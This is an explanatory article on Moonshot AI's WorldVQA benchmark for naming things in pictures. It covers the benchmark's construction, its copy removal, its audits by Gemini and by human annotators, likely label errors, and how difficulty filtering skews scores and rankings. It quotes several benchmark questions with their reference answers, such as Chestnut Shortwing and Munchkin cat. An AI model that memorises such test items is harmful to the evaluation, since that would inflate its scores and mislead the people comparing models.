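# WorldVQA, Moonshot AI's test of whether models can name what they see

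## What WorldVQA asks and what it reported

WorldVQA is a set of 3,500 questions in which an AI model must name the particular thing shown in a picture, such as a species of bird, a temple or an airline's logo. It was created by Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test was built and how the first models did on it. The paper is dated 28 January 2026, and Kimi's research page lists the test's release under 3 February.

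Moonshot tested 16 models at launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 47.4% correct, and Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 came second with 46.3%. In a separate test, Moonshot had five models rate their confidence in each answer, and all five gave ratings far higher than their accuracy justified. These results are from early 2026, and newer models have scored above 50% since April of that year.

WorldVQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that anyone can use to compare models. Interpreting a model's score requires knowing what it takes to answer the questions, starting with how a model gets from a picture to a name.

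### From a picture to a name

A multimodal model takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general design as an encoder, a projector and a language model. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes how an image is processed. The system cuts the picture into small patches of equal size. A vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. The projector converts the embeddings into the form the language model uses for tokens, the pieces of text it processes. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer. The language model therefore produces the name, and its only information about the picture comes from the encoder's numbers.

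Kimi K2.5 follows this plan. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a vision encoder called MoonViT-3D, a small projector, and a language model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for any one token. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. They store the knowledge a model can use without outside help, and the model has no separate collection of labelled bird pictures to search.

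The weights acquire this knowledge during training. For the first stage of Kimi K2.5's visual training, the Kimi Team used pictures and videos paired with text, including the descriptions that web pages attach to images, machine-written captions, and words visible in the pictures. The model predicted the text from the picture, and each poor prediction shifted the encoder's weights slightly toward a better one. A later stage trained the encoder and language model together on roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed pictures and text. If poodles appear often enough beside the word "poodle", the model learns to produce that word from a picture of one. Zhou and colleagues want to measure this store of links between looks and names, which they describe as "what the model memorizes".

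The store is bound to be uneven because the material is uneven. Famous landmarks and big brands appear all over the web, while most species, craft objects and minor buildings appear rarely. A graph of everything ranked by how often it appears has a steep peak at one end, called the head, followed by a long, low stretch called the long tail. Dog breeds show the difference on a small scale. Moonshot's public dataset, *WorldVQA* (2026), repeats the question "What breed of dog is in the picture?" over many photographs. The photograph of a Poodle is labeled "easy" and the one of a Greek Hound "medium". Moonshot assigned these labels according to how many of five AI models answered correctly.

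When a name is not in a model's weights, the model can respond with "I don't know" or produce a name anyway. The invented answer is usually called a hallucination, a term that *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies to outputs that are misleading or unsupported by evidence. Earlier work on pictures mostly looked for cruder cases, such as a model reporting an object that is not in the photograph. WorldVQA tests for a subtler kind, such as a model giving a bird in the photograph the name of a different bird. The release post, Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA*, presents the test as a way to find out whether a model recognises the specific thing it sees or is only hallucinating from visual patterns.

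### When "dog" is a wrong answer

Visual entity recognition means giving the specific name of the thing in a picture, not just its general kind. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model shown a photograph of a Bichon Frise, a small white breed of dog, gets no credit for answering "dog". This rule stops models from earning points with correct but vague answers, which would show little more than that they can tell a dog from a cat.

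A wrong answer on WorldVQA is not necessarily a hallucination. Zhou and colleagues report that models often gave a general word like "flower" when the correct answer was a species. Such an answer shows a gap in knowledge, but it isn't false. The published scores count both "flower" and the name of the wrong flower as incorrect, so the error rate is not a hallucination rate, although the paper presents the benchmark as a precise measure of visual hallucination.

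The samples that Moonshot published cover a range of subjects. One picture comes with the question "What bird is in the picture?", and the reference answer is Chestnut Shortwing, a small Asian songbird. In others, the model has to name a natural landmark (the Cape of Good Hope), a logo (the airline EgyptAir) and a character (Bayle the Dread, a dragon from the video game *Elden Ring*). Most people could answer one or two of these, depending on whether they travel, watch birds or play games. Of all the questions, 36% are in Chinese, including one about Shanhua Temple and one about a stadium in Shanghai.

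Moonshot sorted the questions into nine categories: Nature, Geography (which includes buildings), Culture, Objects, Transportation, Entertainment (which includes video games), Brands, Sports and People. Geography is the largest, with 14.63% of the questions, and Sports the smallest, with 4.06%. Moonshot left the People category, which shows public figures, out of the overall scores because several companies' models refuse to identify people from photographs. It later removed those pictures from the public dataset over copyright concerns, leaving 3,000 questions in eight categories.

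Some of the published samples fit the description of the test better than others. Zhou and colleagues say they are testing the link between a picture and its "specific proper noun or taxonomic name". EgyptAir is a proper noun and Chestnut Shortwing names a species, but the samples also include a "shell bag", a "roll cage" fitted to a vehicle, and a picture of an advertisement where the question asks for the medium and the answer is "direct-mail advertisement". These are fairly broad categories. The required precision therefore varies with the question, and a model has to be at least as specific as the reference answer.

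### Why the questions have only one step

Zhou and colleagues call their questions atomic, meaning that each requires only that the model name what is shown. The model doesn't have to read text in the picture, do arithmetic, or recall any further fact about the thing it has named.

The reason is clearest with a question that is not atomic, such as showing a model a company's logo and asking when the company was founded. A model that answers wrongly may not have recognised the logo, or may have recognised it but not known the date, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the share of such questions a model gets right is the share of logos it recognises multiplied by the share of dates it knows for those companies. A score of 36% could come from a model that recognises 90% of the logos and knows 40% of the dates, or from one that recognises 40% and knows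 90%. Improving knowledge of history would help the first model much more than the second.

Zhou and colleagues contrasted WorldVQA with two existing benchmarks. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,500 university-level problems that test perception, subject knowledge and reasoning together, and some require a Fourier transform. SimpleVQA (Cheng and colleagues) uses only short factual questions, but it mixes recognition with other tasks, such as reading text, counting, or recalling a fact about what the picture shows.

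Wrong answers on those benchmarks can have several causes, and two teams did extra work to separate them. Yue and colleagues examined 150 mistakes by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues is the best evidence that atomic questions are worth having. For a question such as when the person in a picture was born, they wrote a matching atomic question that asked only who the person was. They then tested models on 569 difficult compound questions in three ways, giving them the original question, the atomic question alone, or the original question plus the answer to the atomic one.

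Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 51.7% of the original questions right and 59.6% of the atomic ones, so it failed to recognize what was pictured about four times in ten. When it was given the name of the thing in the picture, its score on the original questions rose to 64.2%, which still left more than a third of them wrong. Across the three multimodal models in the experiment, supplying the name added between 5 and 15 percentage points. The ordinary SimpleVQA score doesn't distinguish failures to recognize the thing from failures to answer once it has been named.

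WorldVQA's atomic question is less new than the paper suggests. Cheng and colleagues had already used such questions as a diagnostic tool, and some of SimpleVQA's ordinary questions are atomic too. Moonshot built an entire benchmark from them, with more questions and deliberate coverage of the long tail.

Zhou and colleagues complain that with compound questions, researchers cannot tell whether a fault lies in a model's "eyes" or its "brain", meaning its perception or its memory. Atomic questions help by removing reasoning and further facts, but they don't fully separate the two. Naming a Chestnut Shortwing still requires the encoder to register the features that distinguish the bird and the weights to store the link from those features to its name, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in either.

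### The same models on three tests

If WorldVQA measured much the same thing as the older benchmarks, the same models should do well on all of them. Readers can check this in the Kimi Team's technical report, which lists scores on all three benchmarks for several leading models of the time. GPT-5.2 is from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.5 is from Anthropic. The MMMU scores are for that benchmark's 900-question validation set.

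| Model | MMMU (%) | SimpleVQA (%) | WorldVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 69.7 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7 | 55.8 | 28.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.7 | 69.7 | 36.8 |

The four models score within seven points of one another on MMMU, but more than 19 points separate the best from the worst on WorldVQA. The order also changes. GPT-5.2 is a close second on MMMU's university problems but last of the four at naming things. Four models are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if solving problems and naming many things by sight are separate abilities. It supports Moonshot's case for testing the second by itself.

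A model's WorldVQA and MMMU scores are not directly comparable, so they don't show that naming things is about twice as hard for it as university coursework. About 94% of MMMU's questions are multiple choice, and random guessing earns 22% on the validation set, whereas WorldVQA offers no options. Moonshot also removed every candidate question that all five of its screening models could answer, then removed some of the remaining easy ones. The scores depend partly on that selection, and the 50% line in most accounts of the launch has no special meaning.

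Zhou and colleagues used human annotators to check WorldVQA's questions but didn't publish how many an ordinary or well-read person would get right, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues had 90 final-year university students answer the validation questions in their own subjects, with textbooks allowed, and recorded scores from 76.2% to 88.6%. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* described WorldVQA's task as "basic visual entity recognition", which made the result sound more embarrassing than it was. The task is basic in that it has one step, but most people couldn't name a Greek Hound, a Chestnut Shortwing and a dragon from a video game.

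It is unclear how much a model's ability to name things matters for other tasks, and Moonshot's two accounts of the test differ on this. Kimi's release post calls better performance on WorldVQA "a necessary step for the next generation of AI agents", meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves. Zhou and colleagues are more careful in their paper. They say it is an open research question whether models that are better at naming specific things also do better on complex practical tasks, and they list this as a main limitation of the benchmark.

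## Writing the questions and checking the answers

Moonshot had ten annotators choose the things WorldVQA would ask about, find a picture of each, and write a question with a reference answer. It then removed pictures that might have been in models' training data. To check the questions, Moonshot used Gemini 3 Pro to assess whether each picture proved its answer, and had a person try to answer each question without seeing the reference answer.

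### Choosing what to ask about

The annotators picked entities from Moonshot's internal word lists and looked for pictures on websites they considered trustworthy. Zhou and colleagues describe the annotators as experts with at least a year of experience evaluating multimodal models, but mention no specialists in birds, temples or aircraft.

The annotators followed four criteria. Each question had to be answerable in one step, and its answer had to match the question's level of detail. The collection had to be broad, with enough questions in every category and a mix of famous and obscure things. Each picture had to be clear enough to rule out other reasonable answers and free of labels or watermarks that a model could read the name from.

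The annotators chose things ranging from famous to obscure instead of drawing them at random. A score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that a model can name 47% of the things in the world, or of what people photograph. Every model would probably have scored higher with more landmarks and fewer songbirds.

To keep the test from being mostly about China, Moonshot also marked the entities specific to China and kept them below half of each category. They make up 36% of the test overall. Where a category had too few entities from elsewhere, the annotators used GPT and Kimi to suggest related ones, then found pictures for them in the usual way. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many questions came from these suggestions. The two models could only suggest things whose names they could already produce, so these additions may lean toward subjects covered in their training text. This probably gives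 GPT and Kimi only a small advantage, since a model can write about a temple without recognizing a photograph of it.

The share of questions written in Chinese is also 36%, and all four Chinese-language samples Moonshot published are about Chinese subjects, including the J-20 fighter jet and an ancient crystal cup. If the Chinese questions and the China-specific entities are largely the same items, a low score on them could come from weak Chinese or from missing knowledge of China, with no way to tell which from the scores.

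### How well the questions fit the criteria

The annotators reused their wording heavily, so the public dataset from Zhou and colleagues has only 583 different question texts for 3,000 pictures. An advantage of this is that a question like "What bird is in the picture?" gives almost no clue to the answer, and few models will guess "Chestnut Shortwing" without seeing the bird. *DatBench* (2026), by a team at the company DatologyAI, tested 27 models on existing picture benchmarks with the pictures removed. The models could still answer over 70% of the questions in one popular benchmark, VQA-v2, because some answers are easy to guess, such as the color of a toilet, which is usually white.

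Stock wording can leave it unclear what kind of answer the writer wanted. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, audited two benchmarks, E-VQA and InfoSeek, which ask for facts about something in a picture. They judged 59% of E-VQA's questions and 47% of InfoSeek's to be ambiguous, and mainly blamed the templates and automatic methods used to produce the questions. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or width. Naming questions leave less room for this ambiguity, so those rates don't apply to WorldVQA, but some of its items have a similar fault.

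One question in the public dataset asks "What breed of monkey is in the picture?", and the listed answer is "Night monkey". Monkeys don't have breeds, and night monkeys are a genus with several species. Another question asks what kind of rabbit is shown, and the listed answer is "Cat-rabbit", which isn't a standard English breed name and looks like a word-for-word translation from Chinese. A model that gave the breed's usual English name could be marked wrong.

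In one published sample, the model must give the "exact name and model number" of a device, and the answer is iPhone 17 Pro. Apple also sells a Pro Max with the same design in a larger body, so a photograph with nothing to show scale may not be enough to tell which phone it is. The "direct-mail advertisement" sample has a different problem, since many people would call the object a flyer or a leaflet.

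Some samples have a type of thing as their answer, like the roll cage or "floor exercise" for a gymnastics event. These are easier to defend, because Zhou and colleagues' one-step criterion covers a thing's "specific attributes" as well as its identity. But they test whether a model can give the right general word, which is a different skill from linking one building or species to its name. Moonshot hasn't published a count of these questions.

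Zhou and colleagues reduce ambiguity about how specific an answer must be by asking every model for as much detail as possible and accepting answers more precise than the reference. A model that names the exact species of night monkey should therefore get credit. This doesn't help when two names are equally specific, like "flyer" and "direct-mail advertisement".

Some pictures may also be too small to identify. According to EvalScope, a tool for running AI benchmarks, images in the public dataset range from 33 by 65 pixels to 3,840 by 3,840. The smallest has roughly as many pixels as a desktop icon. A simple logo might be recognizable at that size, but a songbird probably wouldn't be. EvalScope gives only the smallest and largest sizes, so there may be very few pictures this small.

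### Removing copied pictures

A model can get a question right because it saw the same picture, with its caption, in training. To make this less likely, Moonshot compared every candidate picture with LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, and Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

It did this by comparing embeddings, which here are lists of 256 numbers that each represent a whole picture. The embeddings came from a network that Yokoo (2021) built to find modified copies of pictures, described in *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*. Yokoo trained the network to produce similar lists for altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar lists for different pictures.

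Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. For lists *a* and *b* the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each embedding has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Moonshot set its limit at 0.95, so it would have treated this pair as copies. It discarded pictures that matched and replaced them with screenshots from videos.

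A limit this high should catch a picture that someone has resized or saved again at lower quality. Heavily edited copies are harder to detect. Yokoo built the network for a copy-detection contest, and Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, report that severe crops and pictures pasted onto unrelated ones were hardest for the entrants. Yokoo's system found 55% of the contest's copies when set so that 90% of its matches were correct. Ordinary copies on the web should be easier to find than the contest's, but some will have got through.

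Removing a copy of a photograph does not remove other photographs of the same subject. A model trained on thousands of other views of the Cape of Good Hope should still be able to name it, which is the ability Moonshot wants to measure. Zhou and colleagues say that, with the copies gone, correct answers reflect a model's "genuine internal encyclopedia" and not remembered pictures. This claim is fair for landmarks and animals, which look different in every photograph, but weaker for logos. Every clean picture of the EgyptAir logo is nearly the same image, and a video screenshot shows the same drawing, so there is little difference between remembering the picture and recognizing the logo.

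Companies also train on private collections that Moonshot couldn't search, and some train on video, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. A screenshot is less likely than a popular web photograph to be in the training data, but it could still be there.

### Gemini 3 Pro as an auditor

For the automated check, Moonshot gave Gemini 3 Pro the picture, the question, the reference answer and a few worked examples, with the instruction "Believe only what is seen; reject all speculation." Gemini had to check whether the picture was clear, supported only this answer, and contained everything needed to answer the question. It then wrote out its reasons and classified the picture as supporting the answer, contradicting it, or being inconclusive. Only questions that passed every check went into the benchmark.

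Confirming a name is usually easier than producing it. DatologyAI's team relied on this for *DatBench*, where they gave GPT-5.2 the reference answers and had it look for faulty questions. The WorldVQA results are consistent with this, since Gemini 3 Pro missed more than half of the questions that had passed its own audit.

The audit could discard valid questions about rare things. If Gemini doesn't associate the name "Chestnut Shortwing" with any particular appearance, it can't tell whether the photograph shows one, and under Moonshot's instructions it should call the picture inconclusive. Gemini would tend to fail the questions lost this way, so the audit could have raised its score. DatologyAI's team concede that their own judge may mistake valid specialist material for a defect, and they accept the loss because they have more questions than they need. In WorldVQA, the same loss would affect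 the long tail of rare things that the test exists to cover.

A small bias in the audit would be enough to change the top of the launch ranking. Gemini 3 Pro beat Kimi K2.5 by 1.1 points, or about 33 questions out of 3,000. If the audit removed 33 more questions that only Kimi could answer than questions that only Gemini could answer, it produced Gemini's lead. Such a bias is a much less likely explanation for Gemini's lead of more than 300 questions over Claude Opus 4.5. Moonshot could settle the question by publishing the rejected questions or by repeating the audit with another company's model.

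An auditor can also pass questions whose answers are wrong. The best figures on this come from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a study of ImageNet, a large set of photographs long used to test image classifiers. Guo had two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for wrong labels and compared their verdicts with a careful human relabeling. On 292 randomly chosen photographs, the two models agreed in rejecting about 22 labels, of which about 15 were wrong. They missed another 17 or so wrong labels. Two models that must agree reject fewer labels than one model would alone, so these numbers don't transfer directly to Gemini's audit. But since two stronger models missed about half the errors among fairly common subjects, Gemini 3 Pro probably missed some among rare ones.

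### A person answering blind

For the human check, an annotator who hadn't seen the reference answer tried to answer the question. When the two answers differed, Moonshot examined the question by hand and deleted it if the reference answer was wrong or the picture was ambiguous.

The value of this check depends on whether the annotators could look things up, which Zhou and colleagues don't say. If the annotators had no help, most questions about rare things would go to the manual examination, which would then be the real check. Zhou and colleagues don't describe how that examination worked.

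With a search engine, the annotator could have found the page that the picture came from and copied the name given there. That would confirm that the question writer had read the page correctly, but not that the page was right. Good research can also find errors in the source. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that a snake labeled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. They established this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which would be harder to do with a frame from a video.

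Their project also shows how hard it is for trained people to get such labels right. The seven annotators studied each class before labeling it and consulted a database of expert-verified wildlife photographs, but they still had to keep revising the guidelines as new problems came up. On a set of difficult photographs where OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a different label, the annotators accepted the model's label about half the time and were right the other half. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone, which supports Moonshot's decision to use both.

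The blind check must have produced a human score, the share of blind answers that matched the reference answers, but Moonshot hasn't published it. The score would apply only to these annotators, under whatever rules they had.

Ma and colleagues did publish human scores after repairing E-VQA and InfoSeek. Annotators got 92.9% on E-VQA and 91.5% on InfoSeek, but they had the relevant reference text about the right entity. The scores therefore show that the repaired questions have findable answers, but don't measure what people know unaided. WorldVQA would benefit from human scores both with and without reference text.

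### How many reference answers are wrong

Moonshot says in Kimi's release post that every question has a "single, verifiable ground-truth answer". It hasn't published an error rate to support this or reported how many questions its checks removed, and no one outside the company appears to have audited WorldVQA's labels.

Other teams do give such figures. *WikiVQABench* (2026) reports that human reviewers rejected 85.5% of 2,369 machine-written questions. For *SAGE* (2026), four people each checked a sample of 211 items and accepted an item only if all four agreed. They found an error rate of 3.3% for the questions and answers. A check of that size on WorldVQA would take a few people a few days.

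Without one, the nearest evidence comes from audits of other picture benchmarks. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. The table lists its results beside those of the audits already mentioned. ImageNet-Hard contains pictures that one model failed to classify however the testers cropped them, and about half come from ImageNet. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU.

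| Benchmark | What the audit found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, validation set | About 12% of labels wrong | Volkov and colleagues |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from ImageNet | 32% with no correct label | Guo |
| POPE, "yes" answers | 9.3% wrong, 13.8% ambiguous | Neuhaus and Hein |
| POPE, "no" answers | 1.7% wrong, 4.3% ambiguous | Neuhaus and Hein |
| InfoSeek | About 22% of answers unsupported by the reference text | Ma and colleagues |
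| E-VQA | About 1% of answers unsupported by the reference text | Ma and colleagues |
| MMMU-Pro | 24.3% removed as wrong, ambiguous or illegible | *DatBench* |

The auditors used different standards, and even two audits of the same benchmark can disagree. Neuhaus and Hein's figures imply that about 15% of POPE's questions are wrong or ambiguous, while *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates nearly 10%.

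Of the datasets in the table, ImageNet is the most similar to WorldVQA, since it also involves naming dog breeds and snakes from photographs. Its original labels came from crowd workers with little training, and WorldVQA's questions went through more checks, so an error rate below 12% is plausible for WorldVQA. But even a much lower rate could account for the best-known launch result, that no model's published score reached 50%. If 5.2% of the reference answers were wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got no credit on those questions, its overall score of 47.4% would be 50% on the correctly labeled ones.

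Wrong labels can also change rankings. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE, the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth. The effect was large because the errors were concentrated in questions labeled "yes", which had favored models that often answer yes. Guo found that correcting the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard moved the top ten models by at most two places. Correcting errors in WorldVQA could easily reverse the order of Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but is unlikely to close gaps of ten points or more.

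The most doubtful labels are probably among the questions Moonshot calls Hard, the 28% that none of its five filter models answered correctly. A question with a wrong reference answer tends to end up in this group because a model that names the thing correctly gets marked wrong. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, where 11.1% of all the photographs had wrong labels. The share was 28% among the quarter or so that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

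Moonshot anticipated the problem and had people review every Hard question a second time, to confirm that it was difficult because it required rare knowledge and not because of a bad label or an unclear picture. Experience with other datasets suggests that such reviews vary in quality. The makers of ImageNet-A, which also consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, had people pick out the clear ones afterward, and Guo found wrong labels in about 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet itself. That result is partly due to the makers' screening method, which let in fewer bad labels to begin with. The makers of ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels, but Guo found no correct label for 32% of the remaining pictures that came from ImageNet.

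One Hard question in the public dataset shows why the results of the second review should be published. The reference answer is "Munchkin cat", a breed known for its very short legs, and five leading models all missed it. The breed is popular, so rarity is a poor explanation. The photograph may not show the legs, the label may be wrong, or the models may share a weakness, and each problem would need a different correction.

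## Sorting the questions by difficulty

Zhou and colleagues don't name the five filter models used for WorldVQA's difficulty labels. They describe the models only as "frontier" multimodal models, meaning some of the most capable at the time.

All five filter models answered every candidate question. Moonshot discarded the questions that all five got right and sorted the rest into three tiers by the number of correct answers. It then deleted a random part of the Easy tier, so that well-known things wouldn't dominate the test. The finished set of 3,500 questions has this make-up:

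| Tier | Filter models that were right | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | "more than 3" | 31.16% | 1,091 |
| Medium | 1 or 2 | 40.77% | 1,427 |
| Hard | 0 | 28.07% | 982 |

These definitions leave no tier for questions that exactly three models got right, because with the five-out-of-five questions removed, "more than 3" can only mean four. Since the three shares add up to 100%, Moonshot either counted such questions as Easy or left them out. Moonshot doesn't mention leaving any out, so "more than 3" was probably meant to be "3 or more".

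### A low average by design

The tiers limit how well the filter models can do on the finished test. By definition, none of them got a Hard question right. On an Easy question, the five models' average is 60% if three were right and 80% if four were. On a Medium question it is 20% or 40%. The lowest and highest possible averages for the five models on the whole test are therefore

0.3116 × 0.6 + 0.4077 × 0.2 ≈ 0.27

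0.3116 × 0.8 + 0.4077 × 0.4 ≈ 0.41

If Easy means exactly four, the lowest possible average rises to 33%. No single filter model can score above about 72%, the combined share of Easy and Medium questions.

This calculation assumes that the filter models would give the same answers again. Answers vary from run to run, so a filter model would probably get a few Hard questions right on a second attempt and a few Easy ones wrong. The calculation also covers all 3,500 questions, while Moonshot's overall scores leave out the 500 about people. Excluding them could shift the limits, but not by enough to matter here. If all 500 had been Hard, the highest possible average on the other 3,000 would be 48%, and if all 500 had been Easy, the lowest would be 21%.

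In the launch results, the five best models averaged 40.5%, just under the upper limit. They could have been the filter models, but many weaker groups would also fit within the limits.

Moonshot's selection therefore guaranteed that the filter models would average less than 50%, regardless of their ability. Putting the discarded questions back would raise their scores. Moonshot hasn't published how many it discarded, but if there were 1,000, a filter model that scored 47.4% on the final 3,500 questions would have scored 59% on all 4,500.

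The selection didn't determine the best model's score. One of the five filter models could have reached 60%, as long as the other four averaged no more than about 37%. The selection put no upper limit on the scores of models outside the five. Gemini 3 Pro's 47.4% therefore measures how well it did on these questions, although they were chosen to be difficult for models of its generation.

### What filtering does to the ranking

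Discarding the questions that all five filter models got right can't change the order of those five, because each loses the same number of correct answers. If there were *N* candidate questions and all five models got *T* of them right, a filter model that scored *y* on the candidates would score

(*Ny* − *T*) / (*N* − *T*)

on the questions that were left. Suppose Moonshot had 5,000 candidates and discarded 1,500. A filter model that got 3,000 of the candidates right, or 60%, would keep 1,500 correct answers out of 3,500, which is 42.9%.

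A model outside the five loses fewer correct answers, because it would have missed some of the discarded questions. Suppose an outside model also got 60% of the candidates right, but only 90% of the ones Moonshot discarded. It would lose 1,350 correct answers, and the remaining 1,650 would give it a score of 47.1%, more than four points above the model from the five, even though both did equally well on the candidates.

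These numbers are invented, and the real advantage is probably smaller, because things that five different models can all name are mostly famous and a strong outside model would miss few of them. Thinning the Easy tier also gives less weight to fairly well-known things. This favors models that know more obscure ones and could change the ranking even among the filter models.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a general condition under which this kind of selection preserves a ranking. It treats a model's score on the selected questions as a multiple of its full score, plus a constant, plus a remainder that differs from model to model. The multiple and the constant are the same for every model, so they can't change the order. The order changes only if the remainders are large compared with the gaps between models. For WorldVQA, discarding the questions that all five models answered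 correctly gives those five models a remainder of zero and other models a small positive one.

When a single model does the filtering, other models may still be able to guess many of the remaining questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options and removed the items it could guess. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku got 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from chance, while GPT-5.6, which had taken no part in the filtering, got 51.5%. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) reports a similar failure in a test of matching pictures to captions, where even models from the same family as the filtering model scored well without the pictures.

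Filtering questions against a single model can also scramble the ranking of models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of language questions against each of 18 models in turn. On one set, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. The order of the models depended on which one was used for filtering, and a model usually fell several places when the filter was built from the same base model. Some of the reordering happened because the scores were close together, so a few answers could change a model's rank.

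Phang and colleagues suggested that filtering with a varied group of models might be fairer, and Moonshot used a group. The best evidence on that approach comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. They used nearly the same rule for a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan, keeping the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time and testing that model on the resulting questions. Scores were roughly 8 to 15 points lower than on the full set, but the only change in the ranking was a swap between two models that had been less than a point apart.

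Their figures also show that taking part in the filtering lowers a model's score. All six models they list scored lower on the questions selected with their participation than on those selected without it, by 0.8 points for the strongest model and 6 points for the weakest. A seventh model, Qwen3.8-27B, took no part in the filtering. On the full set it scored 1.9 points below gemma-4-31B, which did take part, but the two were level on the filtered set.

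An effect of this size could explain Gemini 3 Pro's 1.1-point lead over Kimi K2.5 if Kimi was a filter model and Gemini wasn't. If it was the other way round, Gemini's true lead is larger. The effect is much less likely to explain gaps of ten points or more. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) cut 23,250 picture questions to 7,262, partly by removing those that were easy for 12 models. On the reduced set, 27 models ranked in almost the same order as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

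Moonshot could remove most of the doubt by naming the five models. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *WorldBench* for a separate test of reasoning about pictures. They rewrote each question until at least one of several leading models got it wrong, then listed the models they had used and marked them in the results. Gemini-3.1-Pro was one of these models and still came first with 64.0%, though it had helped to screen only about a quarter of the questions.

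Comparisons on the Hard tier alone are less trustworthy than comparisons on the whole test. The filter models start from zero there by definition, so an outside model can look better because the questions weren't selected for its mistakes. A newer version of a filter model has an advantage over the original for the same reason. Anyone using the tier scores to claim progress on rare knowledge would need to allow for this.

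The tiers also become outdated as models improve. Huang and colleagues chose their questions so that the filtering group would score between 47% and 75%. Seven weeks after they fixed the group, 22 of the 108 models on their public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. WorldVQA's difficulty labels likewise describe what was difficult for five models around the start of 2026.

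### Moonshot's case for the filter

Zhou and colleagues say the filter was meant to avoid a ceiling effect, where so many models get nearly everything right that the test no longer separates them, and not to "trap" particular models. Existing picture benchmarks do have this problem. When Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on 18 of them, the average accuracy was above 90% on almost half of the questions. Such questions cost money to run and reveal little about which model is better.

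Very hard questions can be uninformative too. When Moonshot sorted the questions, all five filter models scored zero on the Hard tier, so it did not help compare them. The tier can still be used to measure improvement in later models, provided that the reference answers are right.

The second human review matters because of that condition. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that none of their 12 models could answer, and manual checks showed that 27.8% of these were defective, with a wrong answer, an ambiguous question, or a grading problem. In two of Phang and colleagues' datasets, human annotators had agreed less often on the questions that survived filtering, and the problem got worse with stronger filter models. They warned that using several models wouldn't solve it.

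### Whether the hard questions are about rare things

Zhou and colleagues' main evidence that the tiers measure something real is a comparison with word frequency. They used the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a Meta project that collects captioned pictures from the web by matching captions against a long list of terms. Some terms appear millions of times and others hardly at all. They ranked the terms from most to least common and looked up where each WorldVQA entity's name fell.

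The researchers then fitted a bell curve to the frequency ranks in each tier, separately for each of the nine categories. They included the "trivial" questions, which all five filter models had answered correctly. Trivial and Easy entities are mostly common, and the curves for Medium and Hard peak at progressively rarer terms, although brands and people are more common overall. We would expect this pattern if the filter models failed mainly on things they had rarely seen in training.

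The result supports a general link between rarity and difficulty, but Zhou and colleagues don't give a correlation figure, so it is hard to tell how strong the link is. They conclude that the difficulty comes from rare knowledge "rather than confounding factors like visual ambiguity or annotation artifacts", but the result doesn't show this. If a quarter of the Hard questions were mislabeled and the rest were about rare things, the Hard curve would still peak toward the rare end. Because a bell curve has only one peak, it also might not show a small group of common things, such as the Munchkin cat. Annotators are probably more likely to mislabel obscure things than famous ones, which would make the link with rarity look stronger.

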